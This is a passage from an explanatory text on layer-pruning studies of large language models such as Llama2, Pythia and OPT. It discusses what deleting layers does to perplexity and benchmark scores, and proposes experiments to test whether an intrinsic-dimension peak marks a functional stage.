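The last layer was an exception. Deleting it from Llama2-7B raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 7.60 to 13.37. Deleting only its MLP raised perplexity to 12.35, while deleting only its attention raised perplexity to just 7.65. Men and colleagues suggest that the last MLP works as part of the output classifier. These pruning results are clearer evidence for a distinct final step than for a boundary in the middle.

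The measured damage from removing layers depends heavily on the test. When Men and colleagues removed nine of the 32 layers from a Llama2-7B model with compressed weights, its MMLU score hardly changed, from 43.17 to 43.35, but its perplexity rose from 8.03 to 40.78, an increase of about 2.3 bits in average surprisal per token. Removing the same number of layers from the uncompressed Llama2-7B lowered its score for summarizing news articles from 19.40 to 0.67. Gromov and colleagues also found that Llama-2-70B's scores on school maths and HellaSwag dropped as soon as they removed any layers, even though its MMLU score stayed about the same.

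According to *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), Kim et al. (2026) found that the layers that look redundant, and so removable, in Llama and Qwen models can change substantially with the objective used to identify them.

Later layers are also easier to remove for reasons unrelated to their function. Gromov and colleagues point out that removing an early layer changes the input to almost every other layer, whereas removing a late one affects only the few that follow. Men and colleagues add that the norm of the residual stream tends to grow with depth, so an update of the same size changes its direction less.

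In the hypothetical model where every layer adds an independent component of equal size, Block Influence would be about 0.065 at layer 8 and 0.021 at layer 24. Pruning by Block Influence would remove layer 24 first, although both layers contribute equally. In most models the ID peak comes before the layers that pruning removes, so removing layers inside the peak could do more damage simply because they come earlier.

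Harmless deletions in the middle also don't show that the peak is unimportant. When one of its 14 layers is removed, the other 13 may still produce much the same peak. If the stage is redundant, the model could lose any one of its layers and still need the stage as a whole. To find out whether the peak changed, an experimenter would need to estimate the dimension again after each deletion.

Even a perfect measure of how much each layer matters might not reveal a functional boundary. Two neighbouring layers can be equally important but do different jobs, or differ in importance but do the same job. Better evidence would be that removing layers on one side of the proposed boundary damages one ability, while removing layers on the other side damages another. The pruning studies show that removing deep layers harms performance on maths more than on knowledge questions. It is harder to show that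 removing early layers selectively damages a different ability, because early deletions tend to damage everything.

Comparing Pythia-6.9B with OPT-6.7B could separate the effect of the peak from the effect of its position, because layers 21 to 23 lie inside the peak in OPT but after it in Pythia. If the layers in the peak have a special function, removing these three should cause more damage in OPT, especially to the detection of altered word order and meaning. Brief retraining after each removal would help to distinguish the loss of that function from a mismatch between the layers on either side of the gap. When Gromov and colleagues removed the deepest layers of Llama-2-70B except the last, the model did poorly at first but recovered to about the level of their more careful method after retraining. The reverse comparison, using layers 8 to 12, would be less useful because OPT is still joining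 the pieces of words in those layers.

Cheng and colleagues also suggest restricting the dimension of different layers while the model processes text. One way to do this is to keep only a limited number of directions in the residual stream. But the cloud is curved, so keeping only 20 directions could destroy far more than it would in a flat 20-dimensional cloud. A control would discard the same share of the variation at layers outside the peak. If the restriction did more damage inside the peak in both Pythia and OPT, even though their peaks are in different positions, the high dimension would be more than a by-product of what those layers do.
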